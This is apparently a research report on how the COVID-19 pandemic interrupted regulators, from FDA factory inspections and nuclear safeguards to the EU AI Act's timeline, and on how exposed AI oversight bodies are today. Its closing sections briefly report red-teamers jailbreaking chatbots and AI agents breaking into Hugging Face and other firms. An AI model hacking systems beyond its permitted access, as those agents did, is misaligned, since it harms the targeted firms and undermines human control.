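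The formula works best for tasks that stay in the queue until they are done. A company that has applied to sell a drug, for example, keeps waiting until the regulator decides. But agencies skip some tasks. If a factory was due for a routine visit in 2020 and an inspector arrives in 2022, the agency doesn't make up the 2020 visit. A backlog of routine inspections can therefore shrink faster than the formula predicts, but nobody can go back and see what the factory was doing in the meantime. Testing an AI model before its release is similar, because a late test may still find a fault but can't prevent the release.

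### Drug factories after March 2020

The FDA's inspections of drug factories show both effects. The agency inspects a factory before approving a new drug made there, when it has a specific concern, or as part of routine surveillance. In March 2020 it postponed all but "mission critical" inspections. According to *FDA Drug Manufacturing Oversight During Covid-19*, by Giaquinto, Auchincloss and Schnedar, the agency had planned about 1,500 surveillance inspections for the 2020 fiscal year and missed more than 1,000 of them. Across all types, it carried out 56% fewer inspections that year than in each of the previous two.

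That figure understates how abruptly the inspections stopped, because the fiscal year had begun in October 2019. Monthly counts in *Drug Safety* (Denigan-Macauley, 2021), presented to Congress on behalf of GAO, show that the FDA had carried out more than 80% of the year's inspections before March. From the postponement until the end of September, it inspected three factories abroad, one each in Canada, Germany and India, compared with more than 600 foreign inspections in the same months of each of the previous two years.

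The lowest total came a year later, as the counts in GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) show:

| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections | US inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

At first, the problem was mostly that inspectors couldn't get to sites. The FDA allowed routine inspections only in parts of the United States where infection rates were low enough, and in early December 2020, 49 of more than 3,000 counties qualified. Normal domestic inspections resumed in July 2021 and most foreign ones in March 2022, but travel restrictions in China lasted for almost all of the 2023 fiscal year. According to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2024), the agency did surveillance or for-cause inspections at only 6% of Chinese sites that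 year. In 2019, the share in China and India had been between 32% and 39%.

The FDA carried out 36% fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019, even though inspections had largely resumed. From 2020 through 2023, it carried out about 3,700 fewer than it would have at the 2019 rate, and only a quarter of that shortfall arose in 2020.

The size of the shortfall depends on the baseline. Inspections had already fallen from 1,917 in 2016 to 1,671 in 2019. If they had kept falling at the same rate, the FDA would have carried out about 1,340 in 2023, and the shortfall would be 21% instead of 36%. But the decline had almost stopped by 2019, so the true loss is probably between 21% and 36%.

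### What the backlog displaced

The FDA gives priority to factories it has never inspected or has not inspected for five years. It chooses the rest by risk, using a model based on factors such as the type of drug and the factory's record. It had capacity for 1,500 surveillance inspections a year, about 30% of which normally went to the priority group. It could in principle have made up 1,000 missed inspections in about a year, but only by stopping nearly all its other surveillance.

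Denigan-Macauley warned of this trade-off. The never-inspected and overdue factories made up 30% of the FDA's list for 2020 and 49% for 2021. GAO estimated that these factories would make up 73% of the list for 2022 if the postponements continued, leaving only 27% for the riskiest of the other factories, down from 70% in 2020. A backlog can therefore crowd out more important work after the crisis has passed.

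The FDA eased the backlog partly by changing which factories were due for inspection. Giaquinto and colleagues report that some factories on the 2020 list dropped off the 2021 list after the agency assessed their risk remotely. For 2024, the FDA planned shorter inspections of some low-risk factories. GAO found that this helped raise the planned share of inspections at higher-risk factories for the first time since the pandemic began, but that the backlog still affected which factories the FDA chose to inspect.

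In September 2024, an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2024) found that the FDA still had not made a surveillance visit to about 2,000 factories since before the pandemic. These were 42% of the registered factories it had previously inspected. Most were in the United States, but more than 340 were in India and China, according to ABC News' *5 takeaways from AP's report on the big backlog*.

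The inspections the FDA did carry out were reasonably well targeted. In 2021, 30% of them found problems serious enough to call for regulatory action, compared with 13% in 2019. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, the rate of violations fell. But the FDA carried out so few inspections that the higher rate still amounted to only about 110 serious cases, half as many as in 2019. Unless factories had become much safer, the agency was missing many problems it would normally have found.

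The number of patients this harmed is harder to estimate. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, which caused blindness and deaths. Its inspectors found that the factory had not followed procedures to keep the drops free of microbes. An earlier inspection might have prevented the outbreak. But companies can legally sell some over-the-counter drugs before the FDA has inspected the factory, so the agency might not have visited this one in time even without a pandemic.

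### Why inspections stayed low

The FDA carried out about 600 fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019, and lost access explained only part of the drop. Inspections in China were down by 77. The FDA also accepted European regulators' reports in place of almost 200 of its own inspections, about 100 more than in 2019, so that part of the decline was not a loss of oversight. But inspections within the United States were down by 250, even though normal domestic operations had resumed more than a year before fiscal year 2023 began.

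FDA officials blamed a shortage of investigators. The main pool, which carries out most inspections at home and abroad, has about 230 posts. Vacancies in that pool rose from 20 (9%) in November 2021 to 37 (16%) in June 2024. Across all groups of investigators, vacancies peaked at 73 in 2023, according to RAPS.

Inexperience probably contributed more than vacancies to the 36% drop in inspections. Filled posts in the main pool fell by only 8%, from about 210 in November 2021 to 193 in June 2024, which is too little to explain the drop by itself. But from October 2021 to June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into the pool and lost 105. New investigators typically need two or three years before they can inspect foreign factories on their own, and experienced colleagues have to spend time training them.

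In both 2022 and 2023, 22% of investigators left the pool. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, about 39% would have less than two years in the job. This is close to GAO's finding that 36% of the pool lacked the experience to work independently abroad in June 2024. An agency can therefore replace everyone who leaves and still carry out fewer inspections.

The pandemic was only one cause of these departures. GAO had already linked the decline in inspections between 2016 and 2018 partly to vacancies. The FDA also reduced vacancies in the main pool between December 2019 and November 2021, when investigators were travelling much less, but they rose after that. Officials named travel as the biggest reason people left, followed by pay. One investigator left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to reach China for a Monday inspection. Of the 105 who left, 61% took other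 jobs within the FDA, many of which required less travel.

COVID-19 made FDA inspector jobs harder to fill. More employers offered remote work, which inspectors can rarely do. China's strict controls led three FDA staff to end their postings there early. The FDA used European reports more, so its inspectors made fewer trips to Europe and a larger share of their foreign travel was to India and China.

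The backlog also made the staffing problem harder to solve. Managers discussed cutting investigators' weeks abroad, but did not draw up a plan because the cut would have immediately reduced the number of inspections. GAO pointed out that the loss of experienced staff was already reducing it.

The device centre, whose staff could work from home, was back to normal timelines by about the autumn of 2022. The inspectorate had not fully recovered a year later.

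### The figures for 2024 and 2025

More recent counts cover only surveillance and for-cause inspections. *Somewhere in Time* (Claud and Schwartz, 2025) reports over 1,300 of these in 2019 and 989 in 2024. FDA's *FY2025 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* revised the 2024 figure to 972 and gave 1,248 for 2025, which looks like an almost complete recovery.

This may partly reflect how the FDA counted. The 2025 report was the first in the series to include medical gas factories, almost all of which are in the United States. US inspections rose from 432 to 702, but foreign inspections, which the change would hardly affect, rose only from 540 to 546. The recovery abroad had therefore stalled, and it isn't clear how much of the domestic increase came from including the medical gas factories.

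By then the FDA was also losing staff for political reasons. The Trump administration's layoffs in the spring of 2025 removed about 170 people who supported inspectors, and officials considered cutting routine visits as a result, according to RAPS's *Sources*. The drug centre, which decides which factories to inspect, shrank from 6,058 to 5,044 employees during the year, RAPS reported. These losses would have slowed recovery from any earlier crisis, so the 2025 figures cannot be attributed to COVID-19 alone. In March 2026 the FDA told GAO that it was hiring and looking for ways to lighten investigators' workload, but GAO was still waiting for a full plan to retain investigators.

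### Work that someone was waiting for

The pandemic disrupted drug approvals far less than factory inspections. Most decisions still came on time, and the FDA's drug centre approved 53 novel drugs in 2020, compared with 48 in 2019. Between March 2020 and March 2021, the FDA received more than 13,500 applications for medical products, about 600 of which needed an inspection or equivalent check. Giaquinto and colleagues report that only 48 drug products were late solely because the agency could not inspect a factory.

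Some of this resilience came from work done before the pandemic, since inspectors often visit a factory months before the FDA approves a drug made there. The agency also reviewed records from factories it could not visit. Industry groups warned that longer postponements would cause more delays.

Clinical trial inspections are a useful comparison because the same FDA office carries them out. Inspectors visit the doctors and companies that ran a trial to check whether the data in an application are reliable. McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, counted 461 inspections in 2019, 284 in 2020, 350 in 2021 and 403 in 2023. Foreign inspections fell to 37 in 2020. The number in the United States stayed fairly steady, whereas domestic factory inspections fell by more than half between the 2019 and 2021 fiscal years.

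One explanation for this difference is that every trial inspection in the study supported a pending application, while most of the missed factory visits were routine. Infection risk is a weaker explanation, since many trials take place in hospitals and clinics. The FDA also put urgent cases first among the trial inspections. From 2020 onwards, inspections for priority applications outnumbered those for standard ones, reversing the earlier pattern.

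Drug and device applications come with fees and target dates for decisions. For factory inspections, the law requires only a schedule based on risk, and the five-year limit is the FDA's own policy. Companies complain about late approvals but rarely about overdue inspections. Because applications have fees, deadlines and impatient applicants, the evidence cannot show which of these protected them, though the device centre's record suggests that a legal deadline alone is weak protection.

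An AI company waiting for permission to release a model would put similar pressure on a regulator. Nobody would press in the same way for checks on models already in use, so a law might have to set a minimum frequency for those checks.

### Plans made in advance

A continuity plan sets out how an agency will keep its essential functions running in an emergency. US federal agencies must be able to resume these functions within 12 hours and sustain them for at least 30 days. Such a plan suits a flood or fire better than a pandemic lasting years, because a task that can safely wait a month may become urgent after a year.

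Plans seem to have helped at the ports. The three agencies that had finished their plans kept staff there, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had not finished its plan, sent its investigators home. But the three agencies may also have been better run in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The FDA's factory inspections show how an agency's definition of essential work affects its oversight. In 2021 the FDA put mission-critical inspections first, other pre-approval and for-cause inspections second, and routine surveillance last. That order was sensible for a short emergency, but over two years it left the agency relying more on complaints, tests of imported drugs and companies' own records to find new problems.

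Advance planning also helped regulators authorise vaccines quickly. *Strengthening Vaccine Regulation* (Ostad Ali Dehaghi, Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, 2025) studied 194 national regulators and identified emergency plans with clear legal pathways as good practice. The study lists these plans as a practice that regulators reported, but does not measure how much time the plans saved. Most of the researchers worked for the World Health Organization, whose own vaccine programme the study praises.

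### Checking from a distance

The FDA could legally require drug factories to send it records, and it used this power heavily once travel stopped. Before the pandemic it had used the power for only 10 factories that were too dangerous to visit. In the 2021 fiscal year it carried out nearly 600 reviews of factory records to gather information it would normally have collected in person. It also sent about 700 requests to makers of hand sanitiser after finding poisonous methanol in some products.

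In 2023, these records requests led the FDA to add 72 sites to import alerts, which allow officials to stop a company's products at the border. Of these, 48 had refused to send records and 24 had sent records that revealed serious faults. Early in the pandemic, however, most alerts came from laboratory tests. Of the 64 foreign factories that the FDA put on import alert between March and December 2020, 54 were listed because of problems with product samples, nine because of records requests and one because of a foreign regulator's report.

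Video inspections contributed much less. The FDA carried out only nine in three years, all abroad. The connection was often poor inside factories with thick walls, and American staff had to work overnight to inspect sites in Asia. The company also controlled the camera, so an investigator could not be sure of seeing everything.

A more basic problem was that the FDA had no power to require a video inspection. The agency can take action against a company that stops an investigator from photographing a machine during a visit, but not against one that refuses to show the same machine on video. This even affected the records reviews, which were mandatory. A phone call to discuss the documents would have made the review voluntary, so investigators hesitated to call and often relied on long email exchanges.

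Working remotely also didn't free up much staff time. FDA officials said a remote assessment took about as long as an inspection, excluding travel, and mostly required the same investigators. All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to visit in person except in limited circumstances.

Remote checks suit AI models better than factories, but a company could still choose which version of a model to show the regulator, or withhold its internal records. Regulators would therefore need legal powers to access models and records remotely, and a government would need to pass the law granting them before a pandemic.

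### Relying on other regulators

Regulators can also save work by relying on each other's inspections. The FDA has agreements with European regulators that let it accept their factory inspections in place of its own. In the 2020 fiscal year, it used more than 160 of their reports on factories in their own countries, up from about 100 in 2019. The number fell in 2021 and 2022 because regulators everywhere were inspecting less, so partners are a poor backup in a crisis that affects all of them at once.

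The agreements also do little in the countries where the FDA most needs help. China and India have nearly 40% of the foreign factories that supply the American market, but the FDA has no such agreement with either. In 2025 it recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign regulators, none in China or India, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. The FDA could not have added new partners quickly, since it took five years just to assess the European regulators.

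Reliance worked better for COVID-19 vaccines. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues found that countries which accepted the judgement of the WHO or a leading regulator typically authorised a vaccine within 1 to 5 days, while those that used others' assessments to reach their own decision took 5 to 30 days. Of 145 countries and territories seeking AstraZeneca's vaccine through an international sharing scheme, 101 cleared it within 15 days of the WHO's listing. Wealthier countries and those with more developed regulators tended to take longer, mainly because they carried out the first assessments.

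Many countries can use the same vaccine trial data, but a report on one factory is little help in judging another. AI models are more like vaccines in this respect, because companies often sell the same model around the world. If one government's testers found a dangerous fault, other governments could act on it without repeating the work. But someone would still have to do the original tests, and any mistakes in them would affect every government that relied on them.

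### Inspecting nuclear sites

Nuclear inspection is the closest existing precedent for verifying a dangerous technology. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They live nearby, so they did not need to fly in during 2020. They worked partly from home, following the plant's data remotely and going in for checks that had to be done on site. But some oversight weakened, as the commission postponed mock attacks that test a plant's security and let operators apply for exemptions from limits on working hours.

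The FDA's small offices in China and India gave it a similar but much weaker advantage. Staff in China resumed inspections in October 2020, when colleagues in the United States still could not easily travel there, and completed nine by mid-January 2021. But all nine were for pending applications, and the office had only nine investigator posts, seven of which were vacant by June 2024.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a harder task, because its inspectors travel the world to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It kept its most urgent inspections going in 2020 by chartering aircraft for the first time and having inspectors quarantine. Its offices in Tokyo and Toronto reduced the need for some long journeys, and it monitored many sites between visits with cameras and electronic seals. The agency postponed less urgent work but still issued its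 usual annual conclusions about countries' compliance.

The IAEA is resilient without depending on fees from the sites it inspects. Its treaties give it a right of access, and it times its checks by how quickly a government could turn nuclear material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that would need further enrichment or processing in a reactor. These limits gave the agency a clear way to decide which visits could not wait. An AI regulator could try to time its checks by how soon a fault might cause irreversible harm, but that is much harder to estimate.

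The IAEA found ways to keep its inspectors working during the pandemic, but a political decision caused a more serious loss of access in these years. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency recordings from cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the agency could not make it hand them over. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras.

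## What happened to AI rules between 2020 and 2022

Several governments were already preparing AI rules when COVID-19 arrived. Their experience is more direct evidence of what a pandemic might do to AI oversight than analogies with drug factories and nuclear plants. The best-documented case is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts such laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and adopt them. In January 2020 the Commission published a work programme with a target date for each proposal. It revised the dates in May, so we can compare its plans for each proposal before and during the pandemic.

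### How the EU's AI law slipped

The Commission first planned to propose the AI law in the last quarter of 2020. On 27 May, the European Commission's *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* (2020) moved the proposal to the first quarter of 2021. The Commission made the proposal on 21 April 2021, according to EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), a review of the draft by the EU's data protection authorities. That was just under four months after the end of the quarter originally planned, or just under seven months after its start.

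Between the start of the crisis and late May 2020, the Commission adopted 291 decisions and other acts, almost none of them planned. It wrote that it had to review the timing of some proposals because it was focused on managing the crisis. It also gave more specific reasons for the delays, such as the need to learn from the crisis, consult properly and follow its own rules on preparing laws.

This is close to an open admission of crowding out. But we can't infer from the 291 acts how much time the officials drafting the AI law lost, because many of the acts were probably narrow decisions by other departments, such as approvals of national aid to companies.

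The European Commission's annex to the revised programme lists 71 pending initiatives, counting each separately dated item. The Commission had delayed 29, kept 39 on schedule, and split or temporarily replaced the other three. Most of the delayed items were still due in 2020, and nine moved into 2021. Of about 30 initiatives originally due in the last quarter of 2020, the Commission postponed eight, including the AI law.

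Officials had expected worse in April. Foment del Treball, a Spanish business association, summarised an early draft in *Programa de Trabajo de la Comisión Europea para 2020* (2020) and counted 26 initiatives postponed, 51 at risk of delay and 32 on schedule. That draft included the European Commission's *Annex I* (2020), in which officials commented on each item. The table compares the AI law with two other digital proposals: the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and a revision of the EU's main cybersecurity directive.

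| Proposal | January plan | Officials' comment in April | May plan | Presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | Late 2020 | Could move to early 2021, "but preferably not later" | Early 2021 | 21 April 2021 |
| Digital Services Act | Late 2020 | "Maybe less urgent"; could move to early 2021 | Late 2020 | 15 December 2020 |
| Cybersecurity directive | Late 2020 | Keep the date | Late 2020 | 16 December 2020 |

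The Commission postponed the Digital Services Act at the last minute, but only from 9 to 15 December, according to West France's *European Commission. The digital regulation project postponed to December 15* (2020). In its May revision, the Commission had also kept two proposals on cleaner fuels for planes and ships scheduled for the last quarter of 2020, but it did not present them until July 2021.

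### Why AI slipped and digital services didn't

Consultation is a weak explanation for the timing of the AI law. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper with options for AI rules and invited comments until 19 May. Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020) reports that the Commission later extended the deadline to 14 June, an extension of less than four weeks. WiredGov's *EU tech agenda during the coronavirus pandemic* reports that the Commission had meanwhile postponed its consultation on the Digital Services Act, which opened in June and closed in September. The Commission therefore finished consulting on AI almost three months before it finished on digital services, yet it proposed the AI law four months after the Digital Services Act.

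Low urgency explains more. In April, officials thought both the AI law and the Digital Services Act could wait, and they were slightly more relaxed about delaying the Digital Services Act. By late May, the Commission had listed that act, but not the AI law, among the initiatives that were essential or would support the immediate recovery. Proposals linked to the crisis seem to have done better, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Officials defended a law on banks' cybersecurity by pointing out that bank staff were now mostly working from home, and they were willing to delay rules for a common phone charger partly because the rules had nothing to do with COVID-19.

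The AI law was also hard to write, and its scope was still changing two months before the original deadline. The White Paper had proposed classifying an AI system as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. On 27 October 2020, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, told members of parliament that the Commission would consider only the use, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Commission is abandoning idea of cumulative criteria* (2020).

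The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the Commission's assessments of what new laws would cost and achieve, received the AI assessment on 18 November 2020, considered it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion. It found that officials had not justified their choice of four practices to ban or their list of high-risk systems. It also asked how they could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly adapting, and whether compliance would cost small companies too much. The Commission normally needs the board's approval to propose a law. Officials resubmitted the assessment on 23 February 2021, and the board cleared it.

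By a rough estimate, the rejection accounts for 10 to 14 of the 16 weeks by which the law missed the end of 2020. The Commission presented the law eight weeks after resubmitting the assessment and about a month after the date on the board's published opinions. If the board had approved the first version in mid-December and the remaining steps had taken one to two months, the law would have appeared between mid-January and mid-February.

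The pandemic may have contributed to those weeks too. Distracted officials may have written a worse assessment, and if they had still had a December deadline, they would probably have submitted it sooner. But a rejection in the autumn would probably also have pushed the law into 2021. The Commission already knew about the pandemic when it set its second deadline, and Kroet (2020) reported in *EU tech companies to see commission's AI legal proposals by Q1 2021* that a senior official was still promising the law by the end of March "at the latest" in September. The difficulty of the work probably explains why the Commission missed that deadline as well.

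### Longer delays from other causes

The AI Act appeared in the EU's official journal on 12 July 2024, more than three years after the proposal. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. Most of the rest applied from 2 August 2026, but by then the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the central part of the Act.

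Companies were supposed to show they complied with those rules by following technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, then an extended one in August. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

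The postponement was due partly to the missing standards and partly to a campaign, backed by EU leaders in 2024, to make European companies more competitive by cutting regulation. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and ministers adopted it on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. While delaying these duties, the same law added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

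| Step | Planned | Happened or now due | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI law proposed | End of 2020 | April 2021 | Under 4 months |
| AI liability law proposed | End of 2020 | September 2022 | About 21 months |
| First technical standard published | April 2025 | October 2026 | About 18 months |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |

The liability law would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The 2020 programme listed it in the same entry as the AI Act, and officials suggested in April 2020 that it could wait until 2021. The pandemic may therefore have caused some of its 21-month delay, but the Commission had also decided to regulate AI in stages, with the main law first. The Commission withdrew the liability proposal in 2025.

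The pandemic delay was the shortest of the four, and the later ones happened without a comparable emergency. Missing standards and a change in political priorities delayed the high-risk rules about four times as long as the pandemic and the failed review together had delayed the proposal. Extra time also doesn't necessarily produce a better law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only gained time.

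### What passed in the United States

Congress passed a substantial AI law during the first year of the pandemic. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research. It also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) two years to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Members introduced the House bill on 12 March 2020, the day after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, and it became law on 1 January 2021.

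The bill moved quickly because Congress included it in the annual defence authorisation act, which it has passed every year since the 1960s. That year Congress overrode President Trump's veto to pass the act. The AI provisions had support from both parties and imposed no duties on AI companies. NIST published its framework in January 2023, a few weeks after the deadline.

Bills to restrict AI stalled in Congress. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required large companies to check their automated decision systems for bias and other faults. Its sponsors introduced it in April 2019, and it made no progress in the eleven months before the pandemic. They reintroduced it in 2022 and 2023, again without success. As with the federal privacy bills, disagreement in Congress is a better explanation than COVID-19.

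The pandemic's effect on facial recognition rules is less clear. At a House committee hearing in January 2020, members of both parties criticised the technology, and a bipartisan bill looked possible. The pandemic may have slowed that effort. But the issue drew attention again within months, after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis and protesters demanded limits on police powers. In June 2020 Amazon stopped letting police use its facial recognition software for a year, and Boston banned city agencies from using the technology. Portland, Oregon, followed in September. In June 2020 and again in 2021, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to suspend federal use, but neither chamber voted on it. Cities passed bans at the height of the pandemic, so a lack of attention can't be the only reason Congress failed to act.

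The White House's guidance on regulating AI was also late, though the delay began before the pandemic. In February 2019, President Trump gave the budget office 180 days to tell federal agencies how to approach it. The office published a draft in January 2020, about five months after the deadline, and the final version that November.

### The inquiry that Britain paused

A regulator enforcing an existing law faces a different choice, because companies may be breaking that law while the regulator waits. In February 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating real-time bidding, a system of automated auctions that run while a web page loads and decide which advertisement the visitor sees. To run an auction, companies may send data about the visitor to hundreds of potential bidders.

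The ICO paused the investigation on 7 May 2020. In a statement carried in the News Media Association's *ICO Pauses Adtech Investigation* (2020), it gave two reasons: it had reassessed its priorities and resources because of the pandemic, and it did not want to put undue pressure on any industry. The first reason suggests diverted attention and staff, while the second is closer to relaxing enforcement. The ICO did not mention infection risk, which would have been a weak reason because investigators can study data flows and company documents from home.

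The ICO resumed the investigation on 22 January 2021, after a pause of eight and a half months. In *Adtech investigation resumes* (2021), Simon McDougall, a deputy commissioner, said that the auctions required people's explicit consent, "which is not happening right now". The regulator therefore believed that the industry was still breaking the law. It planned to audit companies, and in November 2021 it told the industry in a formal opinion to remove the privacy risks. The ICO noted that some companies had by then been moving towards less intrusive tracking.

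We can't attribute all of the harm to the pause. The ICO described serious breaches in June 2019 but gave the industry time to reform, and it had fined nobody for real-time bidding by the time the pandemic began. Even without COVID-19, it might have spent those months in further talks.

Another British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), completed a related inquiry. It began studying digital advertising in July 2019 and published its final report on 1 July 2020, just within the legal limit of 12 months. The ICO had no such limit for its investigation. The comparison is imperfect because the CMA was writing recommendations and had finished much of its research before the first lockdown. Still, an external deadline seems to have helped, as it often did at the FDA.

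The ICO's decision to stop its investigation is probably the closest precedent for an AI regulator that is already at work. The ICO was investigating a fast, automated system run by private companies, and it stopped even though its investigators could have continued remotely.

### International agreements

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, kept to its timetable. In November 2019 its member states asked for a global text on the ethics of AI within two years. A group of 24 experts met online in 2020 to draft it, governments negotiated by video in 2021, and all 193 members adopted the recommendation that November. The agency had a fixed deadline, and the drafters were specialists whose main task was to write the text. The recommendation is not legally binding, so governments gave up little by agreeing.

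Other international work continued. Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for research and advice, in June 2020. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, finished its study of a possible AI treaty in December 2020. Neither step created obligations, and the treaty did not open for signature until September 2024.

During the pandemic, China made binding rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. Its internet regulator published a draft in August 2021, and the rules took effect in March 2022. The regulator did not need a vote in parliament, and strict controls were keeping infections low at the time, so the speed is weak evidence of what a democracy could do during a severe outbreak.

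In these cases, voluntary measures mostly kept progressing, while binding ones fell behind schedule in the EU and stalled in the US Congress. Something similar might have happened without a pandemic, because companies and political opponents have more reason to fight binding rules.

### Why a delay of months cost little

The EU set out its first AI strategy in April 2018, according to the European Ombudsman, and most of the AI Act began to apply 100 months later. A delay of under four months is a small part of that period. Lawmakers may even have made up the time, since they wanted to finish before the June 2024 European elections and would probably have done so whether the proposal came in December 2020 or April 2021.

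Passing the law slowly also had one advantage. The EU's original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, which were still under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the EU had finished the law in 2021, it would have had to reopen it soon afterwards to cover these models.

AI was changing more slowly then. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, so it would usually not have released a new generation of models during a four-month gap in lawmaking. The systems that most concerned the Commission, such as software for sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, could seriously harm individuals, but a government could still correct them a few months later.

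None of these measures was pending at a time when a late or missed decision about AI would have been hard to reverse. Developers now release stronger models every few months, so a pause as long as the ICO's could span several releases. The record of 2020 to 2022 is a reasonable guide to how long a pandemic might delay AI rules, but it greatly understates the harm the same delay could do today.

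## How exposed AI oversight is today

In 2020 no government had a dedicated body for testing the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Britain, the United States and the European Union now each have one. All three opened after the worst of the pandemic, so none has had to operate during a comparable crisis.

### Who oversees frontier models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's website lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But AISI has no regulatory power, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that its researchers do not receive information about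 how companies train the top models. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but any access depends on the companies' cooperation.

Its American counterpart changed its name in 2026 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11 million, and the think tank IFP put the operating budget at $15 million. The centre tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but the companies joined voluntarily.

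The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three with strong legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to general-purpose models, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

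American states have some powers too. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services also coordinates California's response to disasters, and in 2020 it was busy buying and distributing masks and other medical supplies. In another pandemic, it would receive reports of AI incidents while busy with the emergency response.

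AI companies' safety teams see a new model before any government does, but the companies decide how large those teams are and what they work on. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". According to ABC News, his administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether they kept their promises.

### How a pandemic could interrupt each task

The table gives rough judgements of how much a pandemic could disrupt each of the main tasks, by cause.

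| Task | Lost attention | Staff diversion | Access loss | Enforcement relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Low | Medium, but high for biology | Low | High where testing is voluntary |
| Investigating incidents | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Writing rules | High | Medium | Low | Does not apply |
| Enforcing rules | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Deciding at the top of government | High | High | Low | Does not apply |

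Access loss is low throughout because most of the work is done with computers and documents. In a test that The New York Times watched in May 2026, AISI staff used a custom program to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. The same team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They could presumably have done both from home. The main exception is testing that involves classified information about weapons, which staff normally have to handle in secure rooms.

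Pre-release testing is more vulnerable to companies deciding not to wait for it. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of March 2026, according to its parent department (DSIT, 2026), or about one a month since it opened in November 2023. If AISI stopped for two months, it might miss two models, and no British law would stop the companies from releasing them. The European AI Office can order a company to give it access, but companies don't need its approval to release a model either.

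Investigations take longer, so they are easier to interrupt. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers were disputing how far the AI Act reached.

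In late November the Commission was still gathering facts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. If the AI Office had instead paused then for as long as the British data regulator did in 2020, it would have asked no questions until April 2027.

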